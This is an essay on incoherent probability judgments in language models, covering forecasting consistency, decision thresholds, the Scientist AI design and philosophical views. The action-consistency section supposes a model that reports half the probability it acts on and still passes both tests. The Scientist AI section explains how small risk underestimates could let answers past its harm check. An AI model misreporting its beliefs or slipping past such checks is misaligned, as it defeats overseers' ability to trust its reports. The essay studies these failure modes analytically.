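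One reply to the objection is to combine the coherence penalty with a reward for accuracy. Pres and colleagues recommend training for consistency alongside the usual objectives, or limiting how far the model can move from its earlier behavior. The accuracy theorem implies that the two goals don't conflict in principle when the reward is based on the Brier score. Rewarding accuracy alone may improve coherence. Andrews cites a 2025 experiment by Chandak and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on the outcomes of forecasts reduced arbitrage violations without targeting them. But training only on correct answers did not reduce the profit on negations in Dragonevskiy's experiments, so the benefit may depend on what the model learns to predict.

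Rewarding a model for accuracy requires questions with known answers, so a developer who wants good forecasts for 2035 has to train on past events and hope the improvement carries over. Training without known answers can stabilize wrong beliefs, as with the fine-tuning that reduced drift in repeated answers.

Another reply is to vary the checks. Paleka and colleagues suggest choosing several at random for each question, or having an adversary write checks meant to make the model fail. Andrews suggests using a second model to write new problems based on earlier results, and wording each problem in several ways. In Matta and colleagues' experiment, a different check did expose the overconfident numbers. When the model's samples included several different answers to one question, it often gave each a probability near 1, and the sum of these probabilities differed from 1 by 5.055 on average.

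Dragonevskiy tested a simple adversary, a small network that received eight unlabeled bets: four that could guarantee a profit and four decoys that couldn't. It learned to put 75% of its stake on the real ones, up from about 50%. The language model trained against it became about as coherent as one trained against the exact best bets, though its accuracy on chain questions was only 74%.

Training can also transfer to wording that the model hasn't practiced. In another of Dragonevskiy's experiments, Phi-3.5 trained with the betting penalty had a median negation profit of 0.005 on a new way of phrasing "not", compared with 0.126 when trained without the penalty. Its profit on the practiced phrasing was almost exactly zero, so some of what it learned was specific to those words.

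A varied set of coherence checks is harder to pass with a simple trick, but it doesn't measure accuracy. A model that outputs 0.5 for everything fails the conditional check. But if A and B are logically unrelated, a model could give equal weight to all four combinations of true and false, which means 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.25 for "A and B". It would pass every coherence check on those claims, even though its answers carry no information about whether either one is true.

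## Which violations should lower trust in a judgment

Almost every language model that researchers have tested gives some incoherent probabilities, so a user who rejected every incoherent judgment would have few left. Five questions help to pick out the violations that matter:

- Does the violation persist when someone rewords the question?
- Could it change a decision?
- Are answers with this kind of violation less accurate on average?
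- Does the error grow when a program combines the answer with others?
- Do the model's actions reveal information that its stated probability leaves out?

### When two points matter more than ten

Suppose a factory owner can replace a machine part for $1,000, and a failure would cost $10,000. Replacing the part is worthwhile if it has more than a 10% chance of failing. The owner asks a model about two parts.

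| | "It will fail" | "It won't fail" | Total | Failure probability implied by the second answer | Decision from each answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First part | 9% | 89% | 98% | 11% | keep, replace |
| Second part | 45% | 45% | 90% | 55% | replace, replace |

The two-point gap reverses the decision about the first part, but the ten-point gap doesn't change the decision about the second, because 45% and 55% are both far above the threshold.

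A reversed decision may still cost little. If the first part's real chance of failing is 11%, keeping it costs $100 more on average than replacing it. If the chance is 9%, replacing it costs $100 more than keeping it. As long as the right probability lies between the two answers, the expected loss from a wrong choice can't exceed the gap between them multiplied by the loss from a failure. A ten-point gap that spans the threshold could therefore do more harm than a two-point gap, but even a two-point gap could do great harm if a failure would kill someone. If the right probability lies outside the range between the two answers, the gap understates the risk.

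Making incoherent probabilities coherent can even make a decision worse. In *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, Konek considers someone who knows that a coin lands heads 20% of the time but assigns a probability of 0.2 to both heads and tails. This person has to choose between two bets.

| | Payoff if heads | Payoff if tails | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet F | 3 | 4 | 3.8 |
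| Bet G | −1 | 6 | 4.6 |

G is the better bet if the probability of heads is below 1/3, or equivalently if the probability of tails is above 2/3. The person's 0.2 for heads therefore favors G, but their 0.2 for tails favors F. The nearest coherent pair is (0.5, 0.5). Switching to it removes the guaranteed loss and lowers the total squared error however the coin lands, but both numbers now favor F, the worse bet. Raising tails to 0.8 and leaving heads at 0.2 would have made both numbers favor G.

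Konek concludes that the size of the guaranteed loss is a poor measure of how well degrees of belief guide action. The same warning applies to projecting a model's answers onto the nearest coherent set. If one of two conflicting answers rests on better evidence, a user should keep that answer and adjust the other.

### Persistence and error

Rewording a question is mainly useful for finding out which remedy will work. Averaging the answers to several wordings removes random variation but leaves the persistent residual that Potash measured. Someone who asks only once gets both, so the random variation is harmless only to people who average.

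The evidence that incoherence predicts error is mixed. Larger residuals were associated with larger errors in Potash's problems, and some of Paleka and colleagues' checks predicted forecasting accuracy much better than others. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016), in *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians*, surveyed economists about the PSA test, which screens for prostate cancer. They found no evidence that economists with inconsistent beliefs about the test had less accurate beliefs or suffered economic losses. One survey on one subject is only weak evidence that the link is generally absent, but it is a reason to test for the link in each new setting.

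### Coherent forecasts that make no sense

Probabilities can also satisfy every axiom and still be absurd. FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* describes a hypothetical forecasting agent that gives 8% to Russia invading a European country other than Ukraine, and 7% to Russia invading Austria. The second event entails the first and has the lower probability, so the numbers are coherent. But they imply that if Russia invades any such country, there is a 7/8 chance (about 88%) that it invades Austria. The axioms allow this, so recognizing that it is absurd takes knowledge of geography and politics.

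FutureSearch, which builds and tests forecasting agents, looks for such problems by having a language model review an agent's forecasts on related questions and change the numbers that don't fit together. In the example, the model would raise the 8% slightly and lower the 7% a lot. The average change per question, in percentage points, measures how inconsistent the agent's forecasts were.

FutureSearch applied this to nine agents that had answered the same 1,430 yes-or-no questions. The outcomes were already known, but the agents could search only a frozen copy of the web from before each outcome. The reviewer worked through the forecasts in date order, so each change drew only on questions the agent could already have seen.

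Across the nine agents, the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85. The agent built on Claude Opus 5 needed the least revision, 0.96 points per question, and was the most accurate, while the one built on Claude Sonnet 5 needed the most, 2.04 points, and was the least accurate. Differences in consistency were statistically significant for 26 of the 36 pairs of agents, compared with 22 for differences in accuracy, as measured by the Brier score.

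The revisions lowered every agent's Brier score, although the improvement was significant for only four. The gains ranged from 0.0003 for the Opus 5 agent to 0.0031 for the Sonnet 5 agent. These gains are small, but the agents ranked second to fifth were within 0.004 of one another. Agents that needed more revision generally gained more from it.

These results don't show that inconsistency itself caused the errors. The reviewer has to judge what is plausible, so it may just be a good forecaster. If so, an agent whose forecasts were far from the reviewer's would tend to be less accurate, and moving them closer would help, even if they were already perfectly consistent with each other. A useful control would be to show the reviewer each question alone and see how much of the improvement remained.

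FutureSearch cautions that Opus 5's training data runs to May 2026, close to the dates of the questions, although several tests found no sign that the agent had seen the answers. FutureSearch hopes to use the measure for forecasts decades ahead, but the questions tested so far all resolved within weeks or months, so nobody knows whether the correlation holds over longer periods.

### Comparing stated probabilities with actions

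A doctor who uses a language model may care less about whether its probabilities add up than whether they explain its recommendations. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* with four diagnosis tasks. Two used real patient records, for structural heart disease and diabetes. The other two used artificial cases from a pediatric specialist's probability models of fever in children and crying in babies.

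For each patient, the researchers asked a model for the probability of the condition. In a separate conversation, they gave it the same evidence and asked it to diagnose the condition, diagnose its absence, or decline to decide. They tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, using 200 cases per task and five repetitions.

The first test checks whether the stated probability reflects all the information the model used to choose its action. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of having a condition, then concludes that 40 have it and the other 60 don't. If the 30% reflected all the model's information, the condition should be equally common in both groups. If 20 of the 40 have it but only 10 of the 60 do, the model's conclusions reflect information that the stated probability left out. A calibration test would miss this problem, since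 30 of the 100 patients have the condition and the stated probability is therefore perfectly calibrated.

The second test is whether actions shift consistently as the stated probability rises. An action such as "diagnose the condition" is worth more when the patient is ill than when the patient is healthy, so the model should shift toward such actions as its stated probability of illness rises. To avoid assuming how much a model values each outcome, Yamin and colleagues sorted the stated probabilities into five groups and used a linear program to look for any set of values that would make the shift go the same way from each group to the next. The result is a margin between −1 and 1, which is positive if such values exist and negative if no values could explain the choices.

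Yamin and colleagues prove that passing both tests is equivalent to matching some nearly rational decision-maker who really holds the stated probabilities. "Nearly rational" allows for some randomness, so the decision-maker doesn't have to choose the best action every time.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test, and recalibrating the probabilities didn't help. To measure how much information was missing from the stated probabilities, the researchers trained one program to predict the patient's true condition from the stated probability alone, and another to predict it from the probability and the action. The table shows how much adding the action reduced the squared error, and the margin from the second test, both averaged over the four tasks.

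| Model | Reduction in error from adding the action | Margin on the second test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 0.063 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 0.112 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 0.052 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 0.074 |

The averages combine tasks with very different results. On heart disease, adding the action reduced the error by 10% to 22%, depending on the model. On diabetes, it reduced Llama's error by about 30% and the others' by less than 1%. Results were better on the second test, where the margin was clearly positive in nine of the 16 combinations and clearly negative only for Llama on fever. In the other six, the 95% interval included zero.

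A model may leave information out of its stated probabilities because it rounds them, not because it is hiding something. If its internal estimates for two patients are 26% and 34% but it writes "30%" for both, its actions may still reflect the difference. The model may also weigh the evidence differently when it has to act. These experiments don't distinguish between these explanations, and all the models date from 2025, so newer ones may leave out more or less.

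Yamin and colleagues also tested ordinary coherence on the same tasks. They withheld a patient attribute and, as in Potash's tests, compared a model's direct answer with one assembled from parts, in this case its answers for each possible value of the attribute. The models were usually much less consistent than a statistical program trained on the same data, and no model was best on every task. Models that did well on the tests of action did not reliably do well on these coherence tests.

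Stated probabilities can be incoherent and still explain actions, because the tests of action never compare a patient's overall probability with the probabilities for subgroups. Suppose a doctor gives a patient a 30% chance of having a disease, but would say 50% if the patient smoked and 30% otherwise, and thinks the patient is equally likely to smoke or not. The overall figure should be 40%, so the doctor is incoherent. But if the doctor treats everyone whose stated probability is above 25%, and the stated probability reflects everything the doctor knows, it still fully explains the treatment. A model could also give perfectly coherent probabilities and not use them when it acts.

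Passing both tests wouldn't prove that a model is honest, as Yamin and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a model always reports half the probability it acts on, saying 10% when it acts on 20%. It would pass because anyone who knows the reported number can work out the real one, so the action adds no information, and because its actions still shift steadily as the reported number rises. An observer might conclude that the model is cautious and treats people at low risk. Comparing its reports with outcomes would show that they were too low, but not whether the model was lying or mistaken. The second test also allows any values, so even a model that diagnosed a disease less often as its stated probability rose could pass it.

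### Averaging over explanations in Scientist AI

Combining answers can make a small error larger. If a program multiplies ten conditional probabilities and each is 5% too high, the product is 63% too high. If half are 5% too high and half 5% too low, the errors mostly cancel. So a small error in the same direction on many questions can do more harm in a chain of calculations than a larger one that varies at random.

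This matters for Scientist AI, a design from LawZero, the research organization that Yoshua Bengio founded. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. Its central part, the Predictor, learns to approximate the probabilities that Bayes' rule would give from a broad set of initial assumptions and a fixed dataset. The data distinguish "this source claimed X" from "X is true", so that the Predictor doesn't learn to repeat whatever people write. Training doesn't reward it for how its answers affect the world.

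The Predictor can answer directly or average over possible explanations. When it averages, another component, the Explainer, proposes statements that might bear on the question, and the Predictor estimates how likely they are to be true. For a mathematical conjecture, the Explainer might propose a sketch of a proof. Suppose the Predictor gives the sketch a 0.7 chance of being sound, and gives the conjecture a probability of 0.95 if the sketch is sound and 0.4 if it isn't. The conjecture's average probability is then 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.785.

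This average again uses the law of total probability, so it can be wrong if any of its parts is wrong. If the Predictor's direct answer were 0.6, the explanation wouldn't automatically deserve more trust, because in Potash's tests answers assembled from parts were usually no better than direct ones. Bengio and colleagues accept that the Predictor "will never exactly represent a consistent probability distribution", and their training is meant to reduce its inconsistencies.

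Small inconsistencies matter more when a safety check relies on the Predictor. Before releasing an answer, the system compares the probability of a specified harm if it releases the answer with the probability if it withholds it. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set threshold. If the probabilities are 1.2% with release and 1.0% without, the log-odds differ by 0.18, so a system with a threshold of 0.1 withholds the answer. If the Predictor had underestimated the probability with release by 0.2 percentage points, giving 1.0%, the difference would have been zero and the system would have released the answer.

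Even with a perfectly coherent Predictor, small increases in risk can accumulate across answers. Suppose 100 answers each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.05, which is below the threshold. If the increases add up, a 1% risk becomes about 60%. Bengio and colleagues therefore say that developers must separately check or assume that the total risk from a series of answers is acceptable.

The claim that the Predictor will be accurate assumes that it learns what statements are intended to mean, and that its answers approach the Bayesian ones on nearly all the questions it will receive. The proof that the Predictor will rarely be confident when the Bayesian answer is not relies mostly on the second assumption. For example, the Predictor can be above 0.99 while the Bayesian answer is below 0.98 only if the two differ by more than 0.01, and the assumption already makes such differences rare. The Predictor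 could still give confident wrong answers to rare questions.

The safety theorem doesn't assume that the Predictor has become accurate. It bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one whose answers would raise the risk of harm too much even with the safety check in place. The bound is the product of two numbers:

- the largest share of dangerous Predictors, before training, among those with similar losses
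- the largest factor by which training could increase that share

Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small, though neither can be calculated directly in practice. Serious harm would usually require many underestimates of risk that all support the same outcome, and training does not reward such underestimates. In their example, a mental-health chatbot could cause serious harm only if the Predictor wrongly approved 100 responses to each of 100 users. If the mistakes were independent and each had a 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

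The theorem doesn't assume independence, but this tiny number depends on it, and the errors of current language models often share a cause. For example, Qwen's first-token readout often rejected both a claim and its negation. A general bias toward "no" might cancel out of the safety check, because the check compares two estimates of the same harm. But a Predictor's tendency to underrate the effects of its own answers would not cancel, and this single fault could produce thousands of underestimates. The training must include questions about harm, so it would penalize this tendency. The theorem doesn't establish whether that would make such Predictors rare enough, which is an empirical question.

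The theorem also measures danger by the Bayesian probabilities, which depend on the data. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, even a Predictor that matched those probabilities exactly could miss it.

### Is incoherence bad in itself?

Philosophers disagree about whether incoherence is a fault even when it affects no decision. *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* treats it as similar to contradiction. On this account, a person is incoherent if they would accept as fair a set of bets that loses under any interpretation of the claims involved, and this is a fault even if nobody offers them the bets. For example, someone who gives a probability of 0.6 to both A and not-A would lose money whatever A means, much as "A and not-A" is false whatever A means.

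This definition doesn't count every pattern of losing bets as incoherence. It excludes the Dutch book argument for Reflection, a principle close to the martingale property. A model whose probabilities drift predictably may therefore have a different fault from one whose probabilities for A and not-A don't add up to 1.

Treating incoherence as a kind of contradiction explains why a user can be certain that an incoherent set of answers contains an error. But it doesn't explain how much the error matters, since probabilities that should sum to 1 are equally inconsistent whether they sum to 1.001 or 1.9. In *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters*, De Bona and Staffel (2017) argue that it is better to be less incoherent, even for someone who can't be fully coherent. They show that, with suitable measures, some ways of reducing incoherence always improve accuracy.

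One way to reduce squared error whether or not A is true is to move the probabilities in a straight line toward the nearest coherent point. If the probabilities of A and not-A move from (0.2, 0.2) to (0.3, 0.3), their total error falls from 0.68 to 0.58. At (0.5, 0.5) it is 0.50. This is the best case for approximate coherence, because even a partial move reduces the error.

The argument doesn't justify ranking different forecasters by how coherent they are. The pair (0.9, 0.2) is much closer to coherence than (0.2, 0.2), but if A is false, its total error is 1.45, compared with 0.68 for the second pair. De Bona and Staffel likewise say that having less incoherent beliefs and having more accurate ones are compatible but not equivalent aims.

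Babic objects that judgments about which of two incoherent people is more rational depend too much on luck, because new evidence can change how incoherent they are. Suppose someone gives 0.5 to A and 0.6 to not-A, then applies Bayes' rule to each number separately. Evidence that multiplies the odds of A by nine changes the numbers to 0.90 and 0.14, so their sum falls from 1.10 to 1.04. Equally strong evidence against A would then bring the sum back to 1.10. The person reasons the same way each time, but looks more or less coherent depending on what they happen to learn.

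In this example, the problem comes from the probability scale. The log-odds of the two answers add up to 0.41 before and after the evidence, because the evidence raises one and lowers the other by the same amount. A measure based on log-odds, such as Potash's residual, would therefore give the person the same incoherence score throughout. This makes log-odds better for comparing models that have seen different amounts of evidence, although people who care about decisions at a fixed threshold still need to look at the probabilities.

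Other researchers doubt that coherence matters much unless it affects accuracy or action. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, find little evidence that violations are harmful, or that people would fail to learn to avoid harmful ones. They also argue that useful rules of behavior can lead to incoherence.

*The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* shows how this can happen with a simple way to judge which of two cities is larger. A person looks at a list of clues, such as whether each city has an airport, starting with the most reliable. They stop at the first clue on which the cities differ and choose the one that does better. This rule never contradicts itself, but one unusual clue can settle the matter whatever the rest indicate. Requiring a lead of two clues before stopping makes such mistakes less likely. It can also produce a contradiction, as with these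 scores:

| Clue | City A | City B | City C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

City C leads A by two clues after the second row, so the person judges C larger than A. City B leads C by two after the fourth row, and A leads B by two after the fifth. The person therefore ranks A above B and B above C, but also C above A. The paper argues that similar tradeoffs are common, though not universal, among people with limited time and memory. For example, people who use many different methods can more easily find one that suits each problem, but the methods may give conflicting answers.

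The accuracy theorem is compatible with this, because finding the more accurate coherent set takes effort that might improve accuracy more if the person spent it gathering evidence. Similarly, a forecasting agent that runs a separate web search for every question gives up some consistency, but each search may find articles that a shared search would have missed. When two of its answers conflict, it may be most useful to compare what each search found before adjusting either number.
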